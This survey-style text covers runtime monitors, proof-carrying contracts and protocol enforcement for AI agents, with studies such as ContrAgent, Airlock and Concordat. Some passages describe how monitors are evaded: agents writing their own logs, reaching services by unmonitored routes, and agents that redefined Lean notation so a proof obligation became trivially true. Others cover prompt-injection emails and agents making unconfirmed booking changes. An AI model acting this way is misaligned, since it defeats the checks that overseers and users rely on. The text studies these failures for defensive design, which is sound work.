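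A ContrAgent contract can require an agent to perform a duty immediately or at some point before the session ends. For example, if the contract requires a receipt as the agent's next action after a refund, the monitor rejects any other action. If the contract only requires a receipt eventually, the verdict stays ACTIVE until the session is about to end. ContrAgent then reminds the agent of the missing receipt and changes the verdict to FAIL if the agent still does not send one.

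*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) defines a task-completion clause that names a target, a condition and a time limit of 30 seconds per attempt. An agent that misses the limit may try again, up to three rounds and about two minutes in total. If it succeeds on the second attempt, the record shows both a verified completion and a missed first deadline. An accepted completion counts as false if later observations contradict it, so a task needs monitoring even after it meets its deadline.

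### Contracts that tolerate lapses

Language models occasionally break minor rules, such as keeping a professional tone, and an agent that had to stop at every lapse would be of little use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that allow for such lapses. They contain preconditions for the start of a session, invariants on the agent's state, governance rules on its actions (such as spending limits and forbidden tools), and recovery steps. Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard rule even once, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers in time.

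Three numbers specify how reliable the agent must be: a probability *p*, a tolerance *δ* and a recovery window *k*. Suppose *p* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.10 and *k* = 3. There must be at least a 99% chance that the agent keeps all hard rules at every step of the session, and at least a 99% chance that, whenever it keeps fewer than 90% of the soft rules, it gets back to 90% within three steps. With 20 soft rules, the agent may break two at once indefinitely, but if it breaks a third, it must get back to two or fewer within three steps.

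Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. The chance that it completes 100 steps without a lapse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery fixes 95% of lapses, the chance that every lapse is fixed is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. This assumes that recovery works equally well every time, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

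The paper's main theorem concerns drift, a score from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how far its mix of actions differs from a well-behaved reference session. Bhardwaj models drift *D* with the equation

```
dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW
```

Here *α* is the rate at which the agent drifts on its own, *γ* is the recovery rate, and *σ dW* is random noise. Recovery is stronger when drift is larger, and on average drift stops changing when *α = γD*, or *D = α/γ*. With *α* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0.10, this gives *D* = 0.2.

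Bhardwaj calls this value a bound, but it is a long-run average that drift can exceed. If *σ* is 0.05, drift is above 0.4 about 4% of the time. Short sessions also look better than long ones, because an agent that starts without drift reaches an average of only 0.09 after six time steps and 0.14 after twelve. Bhardwaj stresses that average drift stays below 1 if recovery is faster than drift, but the score cannot exceed 1 even when recovery is slower.

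The paper's data do not fit the theory well. According to the equation, average drift should change fastest at the start and then level off. In sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2's drift stayed around 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169, and the other three models also drifted more in the second half. Weaker recovery should also lead to more drift, but when Bhardwaj disabled recovery, average drift stayed the same to three decimals for all four models. The paper describes these as independent sessions, which would normally differ at least a little, so it is unclear what the comparison measured. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), restates the drift model without estimating its rates.

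Bhardwaj also built a benchmark of 200 synthetic traces, and the monitoring software found every violation in them. The traces already specify facts such as whether a message contains personal data. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, the perfect score therefore shows that the software applies its rules consistently, but not that it can recognize a violation in what an agent writes.

A separate set of 1,980 sessions used live models. In the main comparison, seven models gave financial advice in 420 sessions, half of them under a contract, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they followed 12 rules. It found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with the contract and at most 0.3 without. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal hidden violations, but also states that the same evaluator judged both groups, which would mean that the agents with contracts broke more rules. According to the sequel, the baseline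 could detect almost no soft violations by design, so the comparison shows the value of measuring soft violations at all.

On average, agents kept 97.3% of the hard rules with a contract and 96.1% without, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the seven models. Agents without a contract never saw the rules, so this small gain may come from telling agents the rules rather than from checking compliance.

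### Chains of agents

When one agent hands its work to another, Bhardwaj's contracts combine into one for the whole chain under certain conditions. The first agent's result, together with a check at the handoff, must satisfy the second agent's precondition, much as in Hoare's rule for joining two programs. If the first agent recovers from a lapse, it must still leave a state from which the second can start. The first agent must also not be allowed to do anything that the second agent's rules forbid, which excludes a sensible division of labor in which only the first agent may send payments.

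Bhardwaj calculates the chain's reliability by multiplying the probabilities that each agent and each handoff succeeds. For five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, that is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 71%. Multiplying is correct if failures are independent. Bhardwaj warns that the product would be too optimistic for agents that run on the same model, since they may share weaknesses.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents fail independently in 18,000 runs of retail and financial tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another and ordinary code scored the results. In a third of the runs, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed in 39.4% of these runs and the second in 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of runs, but both failed in 36.3%. Both failed in 90.0% of the runs where at least one did. When the second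 agent used a model from a different company, this figure was still 79%. Some of this overlap may occur because a bad handoff spoils the second agent's work, but agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output also tended to fail together.

Contrary to the earlier warning, shared failures help a chain, because a chain succeeds only if every agent does, and agents that fail together also succeed together. Multiplying their success rates gives a 38% chance that both Mistral agents succeed, but both succeeded in 60% of runs. Shared failures are a danger when a company uses a second agent as a backup for the first. The company would expect both to fail in about one run in seven, but both failed in more than one in three. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may therefore add much less protection than its own success rate suggests.

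### What a monitor misses

A monitor can only check the events recorded in its trace. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully and does not protect that reporting channel. Schneider's theorem, as restated in the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, requires among other conditions that the monitor gets control at every relevant event and that nobody can tamper with the monitor. An agent that can write its own log, or reach a payment service by a route the monitor does not cover, breaks these conditions.

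*Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) describes a cap on an agent's computing that, like the travel budget, misses anything that wasn't logged. It also shows why the trace matters as well as the final result. In 240 tests of recovery from crashes, the system always reached the right outcome, but in 30 of them its trace differed from the expected one, and repeated calls remained visible. A repeated call may only waste some computing time on a calculation, but it costs money if it issues a second refund.

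Even a complete trace may come too late to stop an action, because some agent frameworks let a monitor examine a call only after the tool has run. Withholding the result from the agent can then keep data private, but it cannot reverse a payment. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore list the frameworks in which their software can block an action before it happens. They also describe a bug in an earlier version, where two parts of the software stored the same facts in different formats. As a result, a rule about personal data worked during enforcement but always evaluated to false during measurement, so one contract produced two different compliance rates.

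Some attacks cause harm without a call that looks suspicious. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others caused harm through the text of its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

To check text, a monitor needs another program to turn it into something measurable. Bhardwaj's contracts can require a tone score of at least 0.7, but a separate classifier has to produce the score. That score may be wrong, even though the comparison with 0.7 is exact. If the classifier crashes and produces no score, Bhardwaj and colleagues record the clause as "unevaluated", because counting it as kept or broken would distort the compliance rate.

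Other clauses concern more than one run, so a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot check them. Suppose a bank forbids its agent to reveal, even indirectly, whether a customer is under investigation. Asking a customer to call back later reveals an investigation if the agent asks only customers under investigation, but not if it asks everyone. The trace of a single conversation is the same in both cases, so the monitor cannot tell them apart.

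## Proving that an action keeps the contract

A monitor tests a call against a rule using only what has happened so far, but whether the call keeps the contract can depend on what happens after it starts. A booking service may add a fee, or charge the card and then fail to respond. A system can instead require a proof, before the call runs, that the contract will hold whatever the service does. The statement to prove is the call's proof obligation, and a program can derive it from the contract.

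### Working backward from a clause

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) shows how to derive the condition that must hold before a single program step for a clause to hold after it. Suppose the step *spent := spent + 1000* adds 1000 to the amount spent, and the clause *spent ≤ 2000* must hold afterward. Replacing *spent* in the clause with *spent + 1000* gives the condition *spent + 1000 ≤ 2000*, so the amount spent must be at most 1000 before the step.

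```
clause after the step         spent ≤ 2000
condition before the step     spent + 1000 ≤ 2000,   that is,   spent ≤ 1000
```

This is the weakest precondition of the step, the least demanding condition that guarantees the clause still holds afterward. A stricter condition, such as *spent ≤ 500*, would also guarantee it but would rule out harmless purchases. Unlike Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient and didn't guarantee that the program would finish.

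Dijkstra also used these conditions to decide when a step may run. In one example, a program must set *m* to the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, so at the end *m* must equal one of them and be at least as large as both. Substituting *x* for *m* in this requirement shows when the step *m := x* satisfies it. Most of the requirement becomes trivially true, leaving only *x ≥ y*. Dijkstra made this the step's guard, so the program performs *m := x* only when *x ≥ y*.

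When a step has several possible results, its precondition must guarantee the clause for all of them. If the purchase may carry a fee of up to 50, the condition tightens from *spent ≤ 1000* to *spent ≤ 950*. For a sequence of steps, one works backward from the last, and each step's precondition becomes the condition that the step before it must establish.

### Code that comes with a proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this method to code from strangers. Some small programs run fastest inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, but a faulty program there could overwrite almost anything. In Necula and Lee's system, the kernel publishes a safety policy and accepts a program only if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

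In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. The policy lets a program read its own entry, but lets it write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes the data word. Working backward through these instructions gives the condition that the tag is readable and that, if it is not zero, the data word is writable. This condition follows from the policy. If the program skipped the test, the condition would require the data word to be writable in every case. The policy does not guarantee that, so the program's author could not prove the condition.

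The producer of the code computes this condition and proves it. The consumer computes it again, as Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), to check that the proof is about the code that arrived. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the proof is usually no longer valid. In the few cases where it is still valid, the altered code is safe too. The consumer only has to check the steps of the proof it received, not find a proof itself, so it can use a simple checking program and need not trust the producer.

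Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which select network packets for an application. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further checks. They were faster than filters made safe by three other methods. Software found all the proofs, but these filters contained no loops, and Necula and Lee named automatic proof search as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Language models have since become much better at finding proofs, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean shows. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay, proposes the same arrangement for AI agents that share code.

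### A proof for every tool call

Most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so there is no finished program to certify in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, therefore requires a separate proof for every tool call. All calls go through a program called the Airlock, which determines what the agent must prove, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can revise the proof or try something else.

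```
state         the facts the contract depends on, such as money committed,
              hotels booked, ratings, visa status and time
constraint    a condition that every state must satisfy
view          the part of the state that the agent can see
tools         the operations the agent may call, each with a model
              of its possible effects
```

A tool's model specifies which states may occur during a call, given an input and a starting state. These include intermediate states, since a service may charge a card before it replies. They also include states produced by changes that the call does not cause, such as the arrival of an email. The model must include every state that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

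The agent often has only a view of the state, so its proof has to cover every state it cannot rule out. For a tool *T*, an input *i* and a view *v*, the obligation is as follows.

```
for every state s in which the contract is active,
                          the constraint holds
                          and the agent's view is v:

    1.  T's model admits at least one state for input i, starting from s
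    2.  every state that the model admits satisfies the constraint
```

The second condition is a weakest precondition for a step with several possible results. The first stops a call from passing just because the model does not cover it. If a booking tool's model covered only bookings of up to 1500 EUR, it would admit no state for a booking of 1600 EUR. The second condition would then be true because there is no counterexample, and without the first, the Airlock would let the call through. Dijkstra had a similar rule, the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", under which no step can be certain to achieve the impossible. Unlike Dijkstra's precondition, the obligation does not guarantee that the call finishes.

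### The travel contract

The paper's main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency, whose agent must arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The constraint has three clauses. The agent may commit at most 2000 EUR, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

In the sample session, the agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, and its agent tries to book a night there for 260 EUR. The hotel has no rating yet, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent books one night there for 900 EUR.

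Suppose the agent is now choosing a hotel for the second night. In the model of the booking tool, the hotel either declines, which changes nothing, or accepts, which adds a booking and the corresponding commitment to the state.

| Requested booking | Total if the hotel accepts | Can the agent prove the obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| hotel rated 8, 1000 EUR | 1900 EUR | yes |
| hotel rated 8, 1200 EUR | 2100 EUR | no, the total exceeds 2000 EUR |
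| Hotel Belvedere, rated 5, 260 EUR | 1160 EUR | no, the rating is below 7 |

In the first row, the total is 900 EUR if the hotel declines and 1900 EUR if it accepts. Both are within the limit, so the proof just checks the two cases. The paper sketches such proofs as single lines of Lean. In the second row, the Airlock rejects the call because the proof must cover both answers, even though the call would do no harm if the hotel declined.

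A booking can provably keep the contract and still be a bad idea. The 1000 EUR booking leaves only 100 EUR for the third night, so the agent may be unable to finish the trip. Like a monitor, the proof obligation enforces a safety property but does not ensure progress toward the goal.

The proof also depends on the view showing the total. If the view hid it, the agent would know only that the current state satisfies the constraint, so it could not rule out that the total is already 2000 EUR. It then could not prove the obligation for any booking that costs money.

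Later in the session, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an outside address. It tries, and the Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock does not have to detect that the email is an attack, just as it did not need information about the commission.

### Keeping a proof valid while time passes

The agent needs time to find a proof, and the state may change in the meantime. While the Airlock waits for the agent, it repeatedly runs a control step, which reads the current state and publishes a new view. A request specifies which view the agent used and how many control steps may pass before the call starts. The proof must cover every state that this number of steps could lead to.

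Suppose a contract allows bookings only before 18:00, and each control step takes at most a minute. An agent that saw the state at 17:50 and allows for eight steps must prove that the call is acceptable if it starts at any time up to 17:58. If it allows for twelve steps, the call might start at 18:02, so no proof exists. A larger allowance gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove, or false. In the travel contract, only the agent's own calls increase the total, so a long allowance does not make the budget clause harder to prove.

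The Airlock also rejects a request if the agent has made another call since the view it used for that request. Without this rule, the agent could use the same money twice. With 900 EUR committed, it could prove separately that each of two 600 EUR bookings stays within the limit, although together they would bring the total to 2100 EUR.

The control step can also intervene when the constraint is at risk. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. The jobs add to the bill even when the agent does nothing, so the constraint must leave enough money to shut them down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 2000 EUR, the jobs cost at most 1 EUR per minute and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. The constraint must then keep the bill at or below 1990 EUR. If the control step waits 30 minutes at a time, it may wait only while the bill is at most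 1960 EUR. Above that, it stops the jobs. The parties must prove before the contract starts that the control step always preserves the constraint, so the Airlock doesn't need a new proof at every step.

### Expert judgments and payment

For matters of judgment, such as a hotel's rating, the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. Here the expert is a language model with a fixed prompt that looks at photos and reviews. The clause refers to the recorded rating, which a program can compare with 7. The agent cannot get a better result by asking repeatedly, because the same hotel with the same evidence gets the rating already on record. In the session, the agent asks for a second rating of Hotel Belvedere and gets 5 again.

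The expert can still be wrong, and a hotel could word its description to impress the model. The proofs take the rating as given, so they cannot detect these errors. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests testing a proposed expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases before signing.

Payment also depends on a proof. Before the work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the agency's fee of 300 EUR, which is separate from the travel budget. To collect it, the agent calls a tool named *settle*, whose model covers only states in which the goal holds. Because the first part of every obligation requires the model to cover the call, the agent has to prove that the goal holds in every state that fits its view. For this contract, the goal is a granted visa and a confirmed booking for each of the three nights.

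In the session, the agent tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the call. Once the visa arrives, the same call succeeds, and the family has no chance to object. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step ends the contract and refunds the family. A similar arrangement already exists for mathematics. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes a program that checks whether a submitted proof matches a given specification. One of its uses is in smart contracts that pay bounties for theorems.

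### What the parties still have to trust

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes Lean 4 versions of its definitions and theorems, with proofs that anyone can check. The main theorem is that the constraint holds from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint, and after that only control steps and calls with accepted proofs can run, both of which preserve the constraint at every moment while they run. The theorem rests on assumptions about the checker, the Airlock and the tools, and applying it to real money and hotels requires further assumptions.

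First, the parties have to trust the proof checker. According to *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), Lean checks proofs from untrusted sources with a small trusted component called the kernel. Several people have written independent kernels, and *Lean* points out that disagreements between them expose bugs. If the Airlock requires several kernels to accept the same proof, a false statement gets through only if all of them are faulty.

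A sound checker is of little use if it checks the wrong statement. An agent that controlled the notation could redefine a symbol so that the written obligation meant "true", and then prove that. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system this way. The Airlock therefore itself builds the statement to be proved, using the definitions the parties agreed on, as the consumer does in Necula's scheme.

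The Airlock must also run exactly the call that the agent proved acceptable. If another program could change the amount between the check and the booking, the proof would not cover the booking actually made. The parties can inspect the Airlock's source code and use remote attestation, which verifies from a distance what software a machine is running. The paper also assumes that the agent can affect the tools and records only through the Airlock.

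A correct proof can still predict the wrong result if the model of a tool is wrong. Suppose the booking tool repeats a request when the hotel's server is slow, and the hotel accepts both requests. The model assumes that the tool never repeats a request, so the agent can prove that booking a night for 1000 EUR raises the total from 900 to 1900 EUR. The state then records two new bookings, and the total is 2900 EUR.

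Finally, the records have to match the world. For payments, the paper shows how to achieve this with a ledger. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to allow a charge of up to 900 EUR, it records 900 EUR in the ledger. It keeps the entry even if the provider does not answer, because the charge may still come. For every payment *j*, this gives

```
amount charged_j  ≤  limit issued by the provider_j  ≤  amount recorded_j
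```

The actual charges, summed over all payments, cannot exceed the recorded total, which the constraint keeps at or below 2000 EUR. Some of the budget may go unused, since the hotel may charge less than the recorded amount. The argument also depends on the provider enforcing its limits. If the provider let a hotel add a 150 EUR resort fee to a 1000 EUR booking, the recorded total could be 1900 EUR while the family owed 2050 EUR.

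Similarly, an authentic booking confirmation shows that the booking service issued it, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the hotel guarantees the room only until a certain time, a confirmation on record supports the agency's claim for payment only up to that time. The paper recommends listing every such assumption before signing, with the evidence for it and the party responsible for it. The parties have to accept the risk of the assumptions that nobody can guarantee.

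Because of the isolation assumption, these arguments don't depend on which agent does the work. They would still apply if the agency switched to another model or the agent turned malicious. A company that uses a payment tool in many contracts can also reuse most of the analysis of that tool.

### Proofs compared with monitors

A monitor must decide on its own, so it can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate immediately. Such a rule can be safe but too strict. For example, a cap of 600 EUR on each of the three nights keeps the total within 2000 EUR, but it forbids paying 900 EUR for the first night and 500 EUR for each of the other two. The obligation permits this plan, which costs 1900 EUR in total. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that, given the tools' models and the agent's view, no safe rule can permit a call that the obligation forbids.

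For a budget, though, this advantage is small. A monitor could add the requested amount to the recorded total and compare the sum with 2000, which is what the obligation requires. Somebody has to work out that this is the right test, but that is easy here. Proofs help more when the constraint is simple but the safe actions are hard to identify. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, a crash is clearly an unsafe state, but it is much harder to list all the situations in which braking or steering would lead to one. An agent that must prove its actions safe needs a proof only for the action it has chosen. In some cases, no program can decide every obligation correctly, but the Airlock can still check a proof of a particular one. Neither mechanism can express the bank's rule about investigations, because a constraint on states also applies to one run at a time.

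The two approaches also divide the work differently. Whoever writes a monitor's rules must make sure in advance that every call the rules permit is safe. With proof-carrying contracts, the agent has to justify each call. If it cannot find a proof in time, the call does not run, even if it would have been harmless, and the client may end up without a trip. The people who set up the contract still have to model every tool, prove that the control step is safe, and establish that the records match the world. ContrAgent's monitor needs a contract and a trace but no model of what a tool might do. The approaches can also be combined. If someone has proved that a monitor's rule is safe, an agent can use that result to prove the obligation for any call the rule permits.

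The practical overhead of proof-carrying contracts is unknown. Necula and Lee's packet filters show that checking a proof can be fast. But unlike the ContrAgent study, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports no trials with agents, and its travel session is an illustration. The paper proposes an evaluation of whether agents find proofs in time and complete useful work with acceptable overhead. The evaluation would report rejected calls and completed tasks alongside violations, because a system could avoid violations by rejecting every call. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, present a proof of concept in which agents repair data pipelines, but they use "proof-carrying" more loosely, for correctness checks inspired by Necula's method.

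*Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with one agent under one contract. In the travel example, the family's agent helps set the terms, but only the agency's agent acts under them. The paper leaves agents that share resources, and agents that subcontract part of their work, to a sequel.

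## Contracts that bind several agents at once

A family's trip may need two agents, one for the flights and one for the hotel. The flight agent promises an arrival before 20:00 if the family's passports are valid. The hotel agent promises a room if the family arrives before 20:00. As in ContrAgent, each contract treats the other agent as part of the outside world. Somebody has to combine the two contracts to find out what the family can count on.

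### Combining two contracts

Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) set out a general theory of such combinations in *Contracts for System Design*. They wrote mainly for industries such as carmaking, where separate suppliers build parts of one product, but agents with different owners are in much the same position. The aim is to let each supplier work independently. If every part meets its own contract, the assembled product should meet the combined one.

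A contract in this theory is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of runs in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. By convention, the guarantee also counts as kept in every run where the assumption fails, so the hotel agent doesn't break the contract if the family arrives at midnight and finds no room. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives the combined contract as follows.

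```
guarantee     G₁ ∩ G₂
assumption    (A₁ ∩ A₂)  ∪  ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)
```

The combined contract guarantees that both agents keep their own contracts. Its assumption is the least that the rest of the world must ensure for both agents' assumptions to hold while both keep their contracts. If the passports are valid, the flight agent guarantees the early arrival that the hotel agent relies on, so the combined contract only has to assume valid passports. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), this is the strongest contract that a system is sure to satisfy when all its components satisfy theirs.

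The family can also replace the hotel agent with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, and the combined contract still holds. This extends Meyer's rule for subcontractors to a whole group. Incer and colleagues also describe an operation called the quotient, which calculates what a second agent would have to promise, given the contract for the whole trip and the flight agent's contract.

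Some contracts are incompatible. If the flight agent assumes the hotel is already booked, and the hotel agent assumes the flights are, no order of bookings satisfies both. Benveniste and colleagues argue that writing assumptions down reveals such conflicts early, when they would otherwise appear only once the parts are joined.

### When each agent waits for the other

Suppose agent A promises to deliver its half of a program if agent B delivers the other half, and B makes the same promise in return.

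| What happens | A's contract | B's contract |
|---|---|---|
| both deliver | kept | kept |
| only A delivers | kept | broken |
| only B delivers | broken | kept |
| neither delivers | kept | kept |

In the last row, both agents have kept their contracts, but there is no program. Under the rule for combining contracts, the combined guarantee is "both deliver or neither does", and the combined assumption excludes the run in which neither does. Something outside the two contracts would have to prevent that run, and nobody has promised to. Two of Singh's conditional commitments can be circular in the same way, since neither becomes unconditional until somebody acts.

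Circular dependencies between contracts are sometimes harmless. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two small programs. One keeps copying the variable *d* into *c*, the other keeps copying *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. Suppose each program's contract requires its variable to always be 0 if the other's always is. Then both variables must stay at 0, because the first program to change its variable would break its contract before the other had broken anything. Suppose instead that each contract requires the program's variable to eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. The same two programs satisfy these contracts too, but both variables stay at 0 forever. A failure to reach 1 does not happen at any particular moment, so neither program is the first to fail.

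Agents can therefore rely on one another circularly for safety properties, such as never editing each other's files, but not for getting work done. The simplest remedy is to have one agent go first: A promises to deliver by noon whatever B does, and B promises to deliver by 14:00 if A has delivered. A shared deadline also works if the contracts follow Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading, under which an agent may break its guarantee only after the other has broken its own. If both agents must deliver by noon, neither can miss the deadline before then, so neither has an excuse to deliver late.

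### One workflow for the whole group

Agents with compatible promises can still get stuck if they expect messages in different orders. One solution is to write the order down once for the whole group and let a program derive each agent's part, a step called projection. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present a system that does this, ZipperGen, in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram of one run, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. A ZipperGen workflow is instead a text that covers all permitted runs and names the participant who decides each branch and loop.

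In one of their examples, a planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the planner sends it to a human reviewer, who sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes a summary from the result and any critique.

Suppose each participant takes whatever message arrives first. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan, and the orchestrator then takes the result, although the workflow requires it to take the critique first. The run can no longer be continued in any way the workflow allows, so the orchestrator is stuck. Requiring the orchestrator to always wait for the critique would not help, because no critique comes when the planner skips the review. The orchestrator needs information about the planner's decision,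 which the original workflow does not provide.

Projection adds a control message with this decision. The four local programs then amount to the following.

```
Planner        write the plan and decide whether it needs review
               send the decision to Reviewer and Orchestrator
               if review:     send the plan to Reviewer
               if no review:  record this
               send the plan to Executor

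Reviewer       wait for Planner's decision
               if review:     receive the plan, write a critique,
                              send it to Orchestrator

Executor       receive the plan, carry it out,
               send the result to Orchestrator

Orchestrator   wait for Planner's decision
               if review:     receive the critique
               receive the result
               write the summary
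```

Every pair of participants has a separate queue for each direction, so an early result waits in the executor's queue until the orchestrator is ready for it. The executor gets no control message because it does the same work in both cases.

Projection turns each message into a "send" in one program and a "receive" in another. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. A decision stays in its owner's program, and every other agent that takes part in any of the branches waits for a control message. Loops need these messages too. If one agent tosses a coin until it gets tails, and another must perform a step after every heads, the second agent cannot know how many steps to perform unless the first keeps it informed.

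Projection preserves the workflow's order even if that order is unwise. In this example, the executor may carry out a dangerous plan before the reviewer reads it. If the plan needs approval first, the workflow's author must put approval before execution, and the local programs will then follow that order.

### What the proof covers

Bollig and colleagues proved two main results in Lean. The first is that the local programs produce exactly the complete runs that the workflow describes, once control messages are deleted. The second is deadlock freedom, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The difficulty is that participants move on at different times, so the executor may already be working on the second half of the workflow while the reviewer is still in the first. The central lemma shows that the first half can always be completed in a way that fits whatever has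 already happened in the second.

The results require messages of matching types, but they don't depend on what the models write. They also cover only runs that finish, so every loop has to end. A model call that never returns can leave other agents waiting forever, and the researchers leave timeouts to future work.

The proof does not show that any model's output is right. In another of the paper's examples, two models each judge from a patient's notes whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. They exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. The proof guarantees that they never get stuck waiting for each other's verdicts. But if both models make the same mistake, they agree at once and the protocol ends normally with a wrong verdict.

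ZipperGen can also have a model write the workflow while the system runs. The model receives the task, the available workers and a list of typed actions. A program then checks the workflow's syntax, its types, and whether each value is available where a worker needs it. If the workflow fails these checks, the model gets the error message and tries again. If it passes, ZipperGen projects it into a separate program for each worker and runs them, so the model doesn't have to write programs that fit together. The workflow has the same guarantee against deadlock as one written by a person.

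In a small test, six older models had to split the calculation of (2−4)·(2+3) + 3/(3−x) among three calculators, with x equal to 2 or 3. The expression divides by zero when x is 3, so the prompt defined the whole result as 0 in that case. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the fraction to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini always needed more than one attempt, but it produced an acceptable workflow in all ten runs and got nine answers right. GPT-4o got seven right, and the three weakest models never produced an acceptable workflow. All the wrong answers came from workflows that ran without a coordination error.

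### Session types

ZipperGen resembles an older method, multiparty session types. A session type specifies the order and contents of the messages in a conversation, and a compiler checks each participant's program against its part of the type, called a projection. According to *What is a Good Projection?* (2026), programs that pass have no communication errors or deadlocks, every message sent is eventually received, and every program waiting for a message eventually gets one. These guarantees depend on the method used to compute the projections.

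Not every protocol has a projection. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines projection as a partial function, which gives no result for some inputs. In the usual versions of projection, a participant who plays no part in a decision must be able to behave consistently whatever the decision is. The orchestrator in the review workflow would not meet this requirement, because it receives its next message from the reviewer in one case and from the executor in the other. ZipperGen uses control messages to avoid this problem, so its projection always exists.

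Session types rely on a compiler to check each participant's program, but no compiler can establish in advance that a language model will follow a protocol. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore enforces the protocol during the conversation by changing which tools the model can use.

### Offering only the permitted tools

In the Python library Concordat, a developer defines an agent as a set of tools and specifies the states in which each tool is available. A refund agent starts with only *verify_identity*. If the customer passes this check, the agent gets *propose_refund*, which lets it propose a refund that only a person can approve or reject. On every turn, the library gives the model only the tools that the current state allows. If the model calls another tool, the library rejects the call before it has any effect. ContrAgent, by contrast, keeps all tools visible and intervenes when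 the agent chooses the wrong one.

The library also checks the protocol before anyone uses it. Every state must have a path to a final state, so that the protocol has no dead ends. If a developer extends the refund agent with an *instant_refund* tool that skips the identity check and the approval, the library rejects the extension and lists the missing steps.

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a customer played by another model. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The protocol had two main states. Lookup tools were always available, but tools that change bookings appeared only when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". With cooperative customers, the standard agent also obeyed the rule, so Sikaroudi had the customer respond to the first request for confirmation by telling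 the agent to stop asking and just do it. If the agent asked again, the customer said yes.

| Model | Agent | Task runs passed | Task runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are guaranteed by design, because the test for a violation uses the same keywords as the protocol. If a customer wrote "yes, but not that one", the protocol would unlock the tools and the test would record no violation. The informative results are the standard agent's violations, most of which Sikaroudi checked by hand, and the small drop in completed tasks. Neither difference in task runs passed was statistically significant.

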